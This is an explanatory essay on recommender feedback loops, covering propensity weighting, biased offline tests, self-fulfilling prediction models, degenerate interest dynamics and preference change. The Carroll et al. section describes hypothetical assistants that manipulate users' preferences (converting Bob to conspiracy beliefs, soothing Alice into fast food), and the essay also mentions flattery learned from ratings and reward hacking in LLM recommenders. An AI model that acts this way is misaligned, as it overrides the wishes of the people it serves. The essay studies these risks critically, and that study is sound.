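Maya accepted afternoons at a higher rate than mornings in both busy and quiet weeks. But a new version of the assistant that ignores how busy the week is would calculate acceptance rates of 0.92 for mornings and 0.91 for afternoons, and start offering mornings. Mornings have the higher overall rate because the assistant offered most of them in quiet weeks, when she accepts nearly everything.

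This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) describes a well-known medical example. One treatment for kidney stones had a higher success rate than another for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall rate was lower (78% against 83%) because doctors had given it mostly to patients with large stones, which are harder to treat.

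*Inverse propensity weighting* corrects for such imbalances. A *propensity* is the probability with which the system chose a given option in a given situation, and the method divides each response by the propensity of the option that produced it. The estimated acceptance rate for option *a* is

r̂(a) = (1/n) Σ yᵢ / p(a | xᵢ)

where n is the total number of offers and the sum covers only the offers in which the system chose *a*. For each of these, yᵢ is 1 if Maya accepted and 0 if she declined, and p(a | xᵢ) is the probability of choosing *a* in situation xᵢ. In Maya's case:

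- **Mornings:** (855/0.9 + 65/0.1) / 2,000 = (950 + 650) / 2,000 = 0.80
- **Afternoons:** (100/0.1 + 810/0.9) / 2,000 = (1,000 + 900) / 2,000 = 0.95

The assistant offered mornings in only a tenth of its busy-week decisions, so each morning that Maya accepted in a busy week counts ten times. This weighting recovers the acceptance rates she would have shown if the assistant had offered each time of day in every week. In a preliminary test of weighting under repeated training, Chaney and colleagues found that it could increase users' utility and reduce homogenisation at the same time.

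### When weighting fails

The formula fails if the system had no chance of choosing an option in some situation. Suppose the old assistant never offered an afternoon in a quiet week. All 1,000 quiet-week offers would be mornings, and Maya would accept 950 of them. The estimate for mornings would still be 0.80, but the estimate for afternoons would fall to (810/0.9) / 2,000, or 0.45. The formula would have no quiet-week afternoon offers to weight, so the estimate would be the same as if Maya had refused every one.

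Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of offers would give 0.90 for afternoons, which is correct for busy weeks but contains no information about quiet ones. For the same reason, weighting can't correct the error of a greedy system that has stopped offering the better option.

Very small propensities make the estimate unstable. If the assistant had offered mornings in busy weeks with probability 0.01, the log would contain about ten such offers, and each acceptance would count a hundred times. One more acceptance from Maya would raise the estimate for mornings by five percentage points.

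The method also fails if the log doesn't record what the system was responding to. Without knowing which weeks were busy, an analyst would see 1,000 offers of each kind and calculate a propensity of 0.5 for both. Weighting by 0.5 gives 0.92 and 0.91, the same as without the correction.

If the old assistant had saved the probability it used for each offer, the analyst could still recover 0.80 and 0.95 without knowing anything about Maya's weeks, because that probability captures everything about the situation that affected the choice. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) extends this idea to records that pair the item a system showed with one it could have shown, along with their relative probabilities. Analysts can use such records to identify average causal effects even when unrecorded factors influence both people's preferences and the pair of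 items. Generative models already calculate probabilities for the pieces of text they produce, so developers may be able to save this information with little extra work, but many existing logs lack it.

An analyst who has only an incomplete log can still estimate how wrong the answer might be. *PUID* (2026), which deals with hidden influences such as a user's intentions or finances, describes methods that assume a limit on how strong these influences are and prepare for the worst case within it. If the analyst knows only that the old assistant's propensities lay between 0.1 and 0.9, Maya's true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.96 for mornings and from 0.55 to 0.95 for afternoons. These ranges contain the right answers but overlap too much to show which time she prefers.

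A bolder approach tries to infer unrecorded influences on people's choices from the pattern of what they consumed. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018), by Wang, Liang and colleagues, describes a film enthusiast who mostly watches westerns but has also enjoyed two Korean dramas, which are hard to find where she lives. An ordinary recommender gives little weight to two films among many, but the paper's method gives them more because her viewing history suggests that she had few chances to see such films and liked the ones she found.

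The method first uses everyone's viewing records to fit a model of which films each person is likely to see. From that model, it calculates a *substitute confounder*, a number for each person and film that stands in for any unrecorded factors that affected what people watched. It then fits a model of ratings that includes this number, to separate how much someone likes a film from how likely they were to come across it.

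The usual correction requires researchers to have measured every factor that affected both viewing and ratings, and no one can check from the data whether they have. Wang and colleagues instead assume that the model of what people watch is correct, that the number of items grows without limit, and that no hidden factor affects exposure to only one item. The last assumption fails if someone watches and praises a film because a friend acted in it, since the reason can't be inferred from their other viewing. The method is poorly suited to Maya's assistant, which chooses between only two times of day and so has almost no pattern to work from.

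On a Yahoo! music dataset that includes ratings of randomly chosen songs, the deconfounding method reduced a standard recommender's mean squared error from 1.96 to 1.77 for existing users. Propensity weighting reduced it to 1.89, though Wang and colleagues set the propensities by a formula instead of taking them from a record of the system's choices. For new users in a coat-shopping dataset, however, the deconfounding method raised the standard recommender's error from 1.49 to 1.54.

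In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) treat observed ratings as the sum of people's true ratings and ratings that the recommender induced. They note that separating the two without a record of what the system did requires strong assumptions. Their own solution assumes a particular kind of recommender whose effects stay limited. That might be reasonable for a film site whose visitors also get advice elsewhere, but it would be much harder to defend for an assistant that arranges nearly all of someone's meetings.

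### Why test data favour the system that produced them

Developers usually test a recommender by hiding part of a log of user activity, training a new model on the rest, and checking how highly it ranks the hidden items that people liked. This protects against memorisation of the training data but not against confounding, because the previous system shaped both parts of the log. People could respond only to items they came across, so a new model can score well by resembling the previous one.

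Chaney and colleagues warned that this affects published research. MovieLens, a research website whose datasets many studies use, recommends films by finding patterns in users' ratings. Methods that work the same way are likely to do better on its data, whether or not people would prefer their recommendations.

Jadidinejad and colleagues found that a few very popular items could decide which recommendation method wins a test. They compared two methods, BPR and WMF, on about 200,000 hidden MovieLens ratings, using a score that rewards a method for placing films people liked near the top. BPR scored higher on the usual test, 0.373 to 0.369. But WMF scored higher on 99% of the ratings, 0.350 to 0.339. BPR's advantage came from the other 1%, which were all ratings of the same four films. On those, it scored 0.695 to WMF's 0.418. When the researchers weighted the two groups by their share of the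 ratings, WMF came out ahead.

They call this Simpson's paradox, although it is a looser example than the kidney-stone case or Maya's log, because here the better option differs between the two groups. They also argue that any reasonable test should rank the method that wins on 99% of ratings higher. That is debatable, because a platform might have good reasons to care about four films that many of its users watch.

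Stronger evidence comes from datasets in which people also rated items chosen at random rather than by the old system. Jadidinejad and colleagues ranked 104 models by the usual test and again using the random items, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.62 for the Yahoo! songs and only 0.20 for the coats. A developer who used the usual test to choose a model for the coat shop would have learned little about which one people would like best.

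Grouping the ratings by how likely the old system was to show each item raised agreement to 0.71 and 0.28. Inverse propensity weighting reached 0.64 and 0.23, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the usual test. The researchers had no recorded propensities, so they estimated them from each item's popularity and assumed they were the same for every user. The result is therefore a reason for caution about weighting by rough estimates, and applies less to weighting by recorded propensities.

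Average accuracy can also hide a large change in what a system shows. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) trained recommenders built on language models, using scores from a conventional recommender trained on past behaviour as the reward. In one test with beauty products, the number of different products ranked first fell from 1,317 to 837, while the share of users whose hidden product appeared in their top ten barely changed, from 8.51% to 8.43%. But among users whose hidden product was in the middle tier, that share fell by between 9% and 56% across the four settings studied. If developers then retrained on the new log, they would probably have even less evidence about those products.

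### Predictions that stay accurate while people do worse

Testing a system on fresh data after its release may not avoid these problems, as in medicine. Hospitals use statistical models to predict how patients will fare, and doctors sometimes use the predictions to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, shows that a model can go on ranking patients correctly, or even improve, while its use makes some of them worse off.

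In a hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients it expects to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so under the new policy they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, and in this example the treatment does nothing for patients with slow-growing tumours, so the hospital now treats only the patients who don't benefit.

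Some invented numbers show what happens to the model's accuracy. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind:

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Hospital follows the model | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises because the two groups now differ more, so the model appears better in the hospital's monitoring even though twenty more people die within six months.

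Van Amsterdam and colleagues define the two parts of this failure separately. A model and its threshold for action are *self-fulfilling* if the model's AUC stays the same or rises after the hospital starts using it. They are *harmful* to a group if that group's expected outcome is worse under the new policy than under the old one. A prediction can be self-fulfilling in this sense without starting out false and becoming true, as a self-fulfilling guess does. The hospital's prediction that patients with fast-growing tumours would die sooner was true from the start. The hospital's mistake was treating a prediction of who would live longest as a guide to who would benefit from treatment.

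A rising AUC doesn't prove harm either. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, and then gave a beneficial treatment only to patients with a good outlook, the AUC would rise because those patients did better. If doctors use a model to find people at high risk of a heart attack and successfully treat them, its AUC falls because fewer of those people have heart attacks. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

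Another common check is calibration, meaning that among patients given a 40% chance of survival, about 40% survive. In the radiotherapy example, this check would reveal a change, since only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours now survive. But it would also reveal a change if the model had helped them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model can be calibrated both before and after release only if using it made no difference to outcomes, either because treatment stayed the same or because it changed only where treatment has no effect. (Perdomo's shop, whose staff made its predictions come true, is no exception, because those predictions need not have been calibrated before the shop began using them.)

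The proofs cover a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that had previously treated either everyone or no one. In numerical experiments within that setting, harmful models could have a stable or rising AUC even without extreme treatment effects. *When Predictions Shape Reality* adds evidence from practice, citing medical research in which predictions that informed resuscitation decisions influenced patients' survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

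The argument about ranking also applies to preferences. Suppose an office assistant predicts who is likely to accept a meeting and writes an agenda only for those people. The others accept less often, but they are the ones whose decisions an agenda would affect. If their acceptance rate falls from 40% to 20% without one while everyone else's stays at 60%, the assistant's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, as the hospital's did. Its predictions look better because it has stopped writing agendas for the people it expected to decline.

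The hospital's standard for harm is harder to apply to an office. The hospital can count deaths without using its model, and nobody disputes that survival is the better outcome. An office can count accepted meetings, but people also accept meetings that don't suit them, as Maya does. The hospital also learns what happens to the patients it doesn't treat, while an assistant gets no response to an afternoon it doesn't offer.

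A randomised trial would still help, but it would need a better measure than acceptance. Researchers could give the assistant to some teams and not others, then compare how much uninterrupted work people managed, how they rated their meeting times, and whether they would have preferred another slot.

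## When acting on the guess changes what the person wants

Maya and the simulated users in Chaney and colleagues' study kept their original tastes. But acting on a guess can change what a person wants, which may make the guess correct.

A wrong guess that comes true counts as a *self-fulfilling guess* only if the system's own action made it true. If a music service wrongly guesses that a man loves jazz, and he later comes to love it because he moved in with a saxophonist, the guess wasn't self-fulfilling.

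### A listener who came to love jazz

Suppose a friend borrows Sam's phone and plays jazz all evening. Sam's music service infers that Sam loves jazz, although he barely knows it and mostly plays folk. The service fills his recommendations with jazz for a year, and by the end he loves it.

Sam's listening record alone can't establish that he loves jazz, since he may be playing it only because it starts automatically. In that case, the guess would look true but still be false. A better check would be to stop recommending jazz for a month and see whether Sam goes looking for it.

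It is harder to decide whether the guess was false to begin with. *HorizonBench* (2026) explains that the economists Stigler and Becker treated tastes as stable and attributed apparent changes to accumulated experience with a good. On that view, the year of jazz revealed a liking that Sam already had. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models this kind of discovery and finds that people learn little about their tastes when their experiences lack variety. If all the jazz Sam hears is instrumental, he can't tell whether he likes jazz itself or just music without singing.

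So whether the guess was right depends on exactly what the service guessed. "Sam loves jazz" was false in January, because he barely knew jazz. "Sam would love jazz if he got to know it" is a claim about his informed preference, and it may have been true all along, even though the service had no good reason to believe it.

The service could test whether it discovered Sam's taste or changed it by giving many similar listeners a year of one randomly chosen genre each. If nearly all of them ended up loving whatever they got, the exposure would have created the preference, and any guess would have come true. If far more of them came to love jazz than reggae, these listeners probably leaned towards jazz already. Many real cases will fall in between. According to research reviewed in *Constructive Alignment*, making a choice changes people's later preferences mostly when the original ones were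 weak or uncertain, as Sam's were about jazz.

Asking Sam in January might not have settled it either. *HorizonBench* describes projection bias, people's tendency to overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their current ones.

A guess can come true and still leave a self-confirming error in place. The service may now be right that Sam loves jazz but still wrong that jazz was the best thing to play him. He might have been happier after a year of reggae, and the service has no data on that.

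### When interest grows with exposure

Sam's taste changed and then settled. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) examines when a person's interests might never settle. It models interest as a dynamical system, meaning a quantity that changes over time according to a rule. In the model, μₜ(a) is a user's interest in item *a* at step *t*. A large positive number means strong interest and a large negative one means strong dislike.

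At each step, the system shows some items, the user clicks on some based on their current interests, and the system updates its model from the clicks. Traditional work on recommenders covers only these steps. Jiang and colleagues add that seeing the items also changes the user, for example by raising interest in an item after a click and lowering it when the user passes it over.

A *degenerate feedback loop*, in which a user's interests move ever further from where they began, has two versions. The overall distance between the user's interests at time t and at the start is ‖μₜ − μ₀‖.

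- Interests are *weakly degenerate* if lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞. The distance exceeds every limit at some point, though interests may return in between.
- They are *strongly degenerate* if lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞. The distance exceeds every limit and stays beyond it.

In both cases, this has to happen with probability 1.

Two theorems give conditions for a single item that the system keeps showing. Interest changes by a partly random amount at each step:

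μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + f(μₜ, ξₜ)

Here ξₜ is the random part. Let F(μ, x) be the probability that the change is at most x when interest is at μ. The first theorem says that interest is weakly degenerate if F is continuous at x = 0 for every μ, and there is some level μ* such that:

- F(μ, 0) < 1 whenever μ ≥ μ*, so interest at or above the level always has some chance of rising
- F(μ, 0) > 0 whenever μ ≤ μ*, so interest at or below the level always has some chance of falling

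The proof uses a band of any width around the starting point. From anywhere inside the band, interest has at least a small, fixed chance of leaving within a set number of steps. Since that chance keeps recurring, interest is certain to leave eventually.

These conditions are mild enough to hold without any reinforcement. Interest that moves up or down by one unit on the toss of a fair coin meets them. So does interest that always tends back towards its starting point, if random shocks can occasionally be any size.

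The second theorem is more worrying because it describes interest that eventually leaves every bounded range for good. It adds the conditions that no single change exceeds some fixed size *c* and that, for some ε > 0, the average change is above ε when interest is high enough and below −ε when it is low enough. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity with probability 1. High interest tends to keep rising and low interest to keep falling, so each time interest leaves a wide enough band, it has a better than even chance of never coming back.

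Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user and a pool of 100 items, drawing the user's initial interest in each item at random between −1 and 1. The system served five items at each of 5,000 steps. The user clicked on an item with probability φ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is the user's interest in that item. This probability is 50% when interest is zero and 73% when it is 1. A click changed interest in the item by δ, and passing it over changed interest by −δ. Each item had its own δ, drawn between −0.01 and 0.01.

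On average, showing an item changes interest in it by δ(2φ(μ) − 1). If δ is 0.01 and interest starts at 1, the first showing adds only about 0.005, but if the system shows the item at all 5,000 steps, interest climbs to about 50 and a click becomes practically certain. If interest starts at −1 instead, it falls to about −50.

The paper states that interest in every item goes to infinity in this simulation, but the second theorem covers only items with a positive δ. When δ is negative, as it is for about half the items, each click makes the user slightly less interested, which pulls interest back towards zero.

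Averaged over 30 runs, the five methods of choosing items ranked as follows, from fastest drift to slowest:

1. **Optimal Oracle** serves the items for which a click raises interest most.
2. **Oracle** has exact knowledge of the user's current interests and serves the five strongest.
3. **Thompson sampling** draws a plausible click rate for each item from its current beliefs and serves the items with the highest draws.
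4. **UCB** ("upper confidence bound") adds a bonus to the estimated click rate of little-tried items, and serves items it has never shown before any others.
5. **Random** picks items by chance.

Under every method except random choice, both the items served and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five.

### Accuracy, exploration and new items

The Oracle is never wrong about the user's current interests, yet it produced the second-fastest drift. It shows the items the user likes most, so the user usually clicks, which strengthens those interests and keeps the same items at the top. A less accurate system sometimes shows items the user cares less about, so it reinforces the favourites less often. A degenerate loop can therefore start without a wrong guess, and better predictions can speed it up.

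Exploration slowed the drift in some cases and sped it up in others. The drift was slower under UCB and Thompson sampling, which showed a wider range of items while they were learning, and a larger pool of items slowed it further. But when Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to the Oracle's rankings, the drift sped up. Without noise, the Oracle tended to keep showing the items that happened to start on top, even if clicks strengthened those interests only slowly. A little noise helped it find items whose appeal grew faster. With more noise, its choices became less focused on any favourite and the drift slowed again.

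Offering an afternoon could help Maya's assistant find out what she already wants. In this simulation, exploration can also help a system find the interests that are easiest to inflate. Even purely random choice from a fixed pool eventually causes drift, because the system keeps returning to the same items.

New items help by reducing how often the system shows each one. In another test, the researchers let the pool grow to 100 + 5tᵑ items after *t* steps. With η = 0.5, the pool reaches 600 items after 10,000 steps and 50,000 showings, an average of about 83 showings per item. This growth rate stopped the drift under random choice and very nearly stopped it under UCB. Under Thompson sampling, the drift stopped only with η = 1, when five new items arrive for every five shown. Under both Oracles, the drift continued at every growth rate tested.

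One drawback of this remedy is that with η = 1, UCB never has to show the same item twice, so the user would never get a favourite song again. The remedy also works only when the set of options can keep growing. A video site gets new videos all the time, but a music service can't invent five genres at every step, and Maya has only one afternoon a day.

### Tastes with limits

One objection is that Jiang and colleagues let interest grow without limit, whereas real people get bored. Rescaling answers part of this objection. If interest has to stay between 0 and 1, it can still keep getting closer to 1, and the theorems apply once the scale is stretched so that 1 lies at infinity.

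Boredom is a more serious problem for the model because it changes the direction in which interest moves. An appendix to the paper considers a simple version without randomness:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

If k is positive, interest almost always grows exponentially. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. For example, with k = −0.1 and b = 0.2, it settles at 2 wherever it starts. So whether a degenerate loop can occur depends on whether high interest tends to increase further or fade.

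Some later models let users resist. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), people monitor how their opinions are changing and decide whether to consume recommended content with the aim of limiting the drift. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user who doesn't cut back on using the system ends up with a weighted average of their innate opinion and the position the recommendations favour. One who gradually uses the system less drifts back to their innate opinion, but in the long run gets no benefit from it. A user who cuts back only as the drift approaches a limit they have chosen can keep some of the benefit.

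A bounded taste can still make a guess self-fulfilling. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, study a recommender that wrongly assumes tastes are fixed. Each recommendation moves the user's taste ψ part of the way towards the recommended item's attributes *w*:

ψₜ₊₁ = ψₜ + βₜ(w − ψₜ)

The step size βₜ shrinks over time because people's early experiences tend to affect them most. The user's taste stays bounded because it only moves towards items that exist. The equations imply that, at equilibrium, the system's estimate equals the user's taste, and both equal the average of what the system recommends.

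Suppose Sam's service has only jazz and folk, and recommends each in proportion to e^(*a* × his estimated liking for it). The larger *a* is, the more heavily the service exploits its current estimate. If *a* is 2 or less, the only resting point is an even split. If *a* is 4, the even split is unstable, and there are two stable resting points, at about 98% jazz and 98% folk. At either of these, the estimate of Sam's taste is exactly right, but early chance recommendations may have decided which one he reached. This fits Lankireddy and colleagues' general finding that algorithms that exploit more can polarise users.

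How much people like something changes as it becomes familiar. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) cites an experiment in which each extra exposure raised people's ratings by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. At that rate, 30 exposures would take someone from the lowest rating to the highest, so the effect can't continue for long. *Ex2Vec* (2023) bases a recommender on the idea that liking rises at first and then falls as boredom sets in.

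Data from the music service Deezer show this pattern for individual songs. In *Discovery Dynamics*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022) followed about 125,000 users who encountered at least one of 124 newly released tracks 40 times within two months. They counted a user as interested if they listened for at least 30 seconds. In the fitted curve, interest peaked at 12 exposures. But the curve is shallow. The chance of listening was about 79% early on and about 75% by the fortieth exposure. For classic rock albums, which most listeners already knew, interest only declined.

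These users were mostly fans, since few others would hear a new song 40 times in two months. The study also measured songs, not genres. Sam could tire of one jazz record after another while wanting more and more jazz, so boredom with individual items doesn't rule out a degenerate loop in categories.

### Which of a person's preferences to serve

None of these models addresses whether a change is bad for the person. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what a system should aim for when its actions can change the standard used to judge them.

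Engineers often describe decisions over time with a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function normally stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a whole family of reward functions, in what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

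M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of world states and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of *cognitive states* the person can be in, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ gives the scores the person would award in state θ. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action *a* moves the world from *s* to *s′* and the person from θ to θ′. The person can score the same step differently in each θ, and the definition includes no rule for choosing which score should count.

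In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. If it does nothing, he remains a non-believer, or becomes one again if he had come to believe. Bob currently doesn't want to see the theories, even if he were to become a believer. If he did become one, he would always want to see them, even if he later stopped believing.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
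|---|---|---|
| Score from Bob as he is now | +10 | −100 |
| Score from Bob as a believer | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time of each step. Showing him conspiracy theories for three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, while doing nothing earns +30. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns 0, while doing nothing earns +20. So a system that plans at least three steps ahead converts Bob against his original wishes.

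Their other leading example is closer to everyday assistants. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to order fast food. For an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might work better than continually encouraging her to eat well. If it does this, Alice ends up truly satisfied with a way of eating that would have horrified her at the start. If the assistant had guessed early on that she would be happier with fast food, its reassurance made that guess true.

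A third person, Derek, comes from the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if his assistant motivates him to become one, he will hate it. Carroll and colleagues use cases like these to test eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose scores count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at the time of each step | Converts Bob if the system plans at least three steps ahead |
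| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts Bob even if the system plans only one step ahead |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Keeps Bob a believer if he starts as one, and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have given over time without the system | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how they would have changed without it | Leaves the system doing nothing in most of the examples |
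| Myopic reward | The person's current ones, for the next step only | Permits clickbait, whose costs come later |
| Privileged reward | Those of one chosen version of the person | Requires someone to choose the version, and can still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Leaves the system doing nothing for Bob and Derek |

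Existing systems resemble the riskier entries. Recommenders that maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Developers usually train chatbots on the ratings people give after reading a response. This is closer to final reward and can encourage flattery.

ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability) is the most cautious of the eight, but it doesn't always require inaction. Charlie, another of Carroll and colleagues' characters, wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than his target. The assistant can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. ParetoUD allows this, and the researchers label the result hard to assess.

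Shortening the system's planning horizon helps in Bob's case, but not with clickbait, which earns reward immediately and erodes trust later. With a longer horizon, the system can account for the lost trust, but it also has time to benefit from changing people in other ways. The paper proves that, in a class of simple cases, real-time reward will favour changing the person over a long enough horizon if the change permanently raises the average score they give. Converting Bob would raise his average from 10 to 100 per step.

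No formula can be expected to solve this using the scores alone. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while tired but would welcome them once energised. Her scores are identical to Bob's, so any rule that uses only the scores and the effects of each action must treat them alike. Yet many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

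### Replies and later work

Defenders of real-time reward could reply that if Bob's scores are right, converting him is best, because he gains more as a believer than he loses at first. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes the points Bob awards now and those he would award as a believer are on the same scale, which many philosophers dispute. Letting the present Bob object more strongly when the system plans further ahead wouldn't help either, because the believing Bob could raise his own scores in response, and each would keep raising them to outweigh the other.

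Another reply is that Bob's beliefs have changed but his basic wants have not. A system could judge every step by what he would want if his beliefs were correct. Carroll and colleagues mention this option, which is close to the standard of informed preference. It would protect Bob if the conspiracy theories are false, but it gives no clear answer for Sam, who has no false belief about jazz, or for Diana, who fully understands what exercise involves.

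Work from 2026 has mostly broadened the problem. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference the system induced differs from the flourishing that comes from an informed commitment the person can still revise. It warns that an AI acting on someone's stated goal could gradually reduce their ability to change it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines how, in a population rather than a single user, the strength of alignment interacts with social networks, differences between people and a changing environment.

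*Constructive Alignment* offers the most direct alternative. It objects that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, and that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not always bad. It proposes maximising an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to limits on how the system may change them. One limit caps the conflict between someone's short-term wants, goals, identity and values, added up over time:

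J_coh = Σ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh

D_coh measures how far these layers disagree at time *t* in situation sₜ, γ sets the weight given to later conflict, and ε_coh is the most conflict the system may cause. This limit could keep an assistant from satisfying Alice's craving for fast food at the expense of her commitment to her health. But someone has to set ε_coh, and the paper offers an untested sketch to build on.

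Another of its limits requires the person to endorse the whole course of events afterwards, judging by the preferences they end up with. Bob the believer would endorse his conversion, so this limit alone wouldn't protect him. He would have to rely on the proposal's other safeguards, which include limits on manipulation and a requirement that changes in people's values rest on sound beliefs.

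## How strong these loops are on real platforms

Researchers choose how strongly recommendations affect people in a simulation, but on a real platform they have to measure it. Some teams have measured *exposure*, the range of things people see or consume. Others have measured *taste*, including people's opinions. A few have measured *response*, the share of people's actions that happen only because of the recommendation. A recommender can have a large effect on one of these and almost none on the others, so findings that seem to conflict can all be correct.

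### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Someone looking at winter gloves on Amazon clicks on a recommended hat. The click is attributed to the recommender, but the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, call a click a convenience click if the shopper would have found the product without the recommendation, and they estimate how common such clicks are.

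The study used nine months of browsing logs from 2.1 million people in 2013 and 2014. It looked for products whose visits suddenly jumped to at least five times the usual level while direct visits to the products recommended beside them, such as visits from search, stayed fairly steady. The steady direct traffic suggests that demand for the recommended product hadn't changed, so any extra clicks came from more people seeing the recommendation. This rules out cases such as a novelist's television appearance that sends viewers looking for all of the novelist's books.

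In an invented example, a product normally gets 100 visits a week, which lead to 12 clicks on its recommendations. One day 1,000 extra people visit, and the recommendations get 30 extra clicks, so the recommendations cause about 3 clicks per 100 visits. They therefore account for only 3 of the usual 12 clicks, and the other 9 would probably have happened some other way. Across about 4,300 real jumps in traffic, Sharma and colleagues found a causal click rate of about 3%. They concluded that at least 75% of the recommendation clicks on these products would probably have occurred without the recommender.

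So most of the clicks reflected interest people already had, which counts against the idea that Amazon's click data mainly showed the effects of its own recommendations. But the estimate comes from people who arrived in a sudden rush. If they were merely curious, they may have clicked on recommendations less than regular visitors do, and the recommender's real share of clicks would be larger. The estimate also leaves out products that Amazon didn't recommend, which are the ones a self-confirming error would concern.

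Netflix has more recent figures. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a model of viewing choices to data from two million US users. They compared how likely people were to watch a title that Netflix recommended to them with how likely an average user was to watch it without a recommendation, and split the gap into three parts:

| Why people who got the recommendation watched more | Share of the gap |
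|---|---|
| They were more likely to watch the title anyway | 51.3% |
| A recommendation has an especially large effect on the people Netflix chose | 41.9% |
| A recommendation makes even an average user more likely to watch | 6.8% |

On Netflix, prominence alone seems to explain little of the gap. It is the smallest part, and it covers cases like a busy viewer letting a cooking show run because it was at the top of the screen. But nearly half of the gap depends on the recommendation in some way, so Netflix would be wrong to assume people would have sought out all that viewing themselves.

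Zielnicki and colleagues checked their model against an experiment that randomly made some categories more or less prominent. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated with the results at 0.86. The split still relies on the model, which infers each person's taste from what they have watched. Netflix's earlier recommendations helped produce those viewing histories, so some of the interest that people had "anyway" may have come from the recommender.

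The figures also depend on the recommendation algorithm. The model implies that if Netflix went back to matrix factorisation, the method it used about a decade earlier, the two effects of recommending would be nearly equal in size. Engagement would fall by 4%, and people would watch a narrower variety of titles. This is a good reason to treat older field results, including Amazon's, as evidence only about the systems of their time.

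### Do people's choices narrow?

A study in Nguyen (2014) followed users of the film site MovieLens over time and measured how similar in content the films they rated were. The study excluded each person's first 15 ratings and the three months after those, when many people rate films they saw before joining. It divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and compared people who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks with people who never took any.

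Nguyen, Hui and colleagues found that users' film choices narrowed over time, but less among people who took the site's recommendations. They describe the narrowing of the recommendations themselves as slight, and report that people who took them also rated films more highly. These findings on narrowing concern exposure, and because users chose whether to take recommendations, the difference between the groups may only reflect that adventurous people are more willing to take suggestions.

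*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) reproduces the result in a model. Each simulated user consumes increasingly similar items even without a recommender. Recommendations widen each user's range but make different users' choices more alike. For example, if ten people each watch two genres and no two people share a genre, the group watches twenty genres. If a recommender then gets everyone to watch the same three, each person's range grows to three genres while the group's shrinks to three. Barlacchi and colleagues call a similar pattern the diversity paradox, and note that even large experiments on diversity reach opposite conclusions.

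*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses a newer experiment with a much larger sample, about 8.56 million Netflix subscribers, which ran for 60 days between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the test. The improvements increased total viewing and shifted both recommendations and viewing from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, but had very little effect on niche titles.

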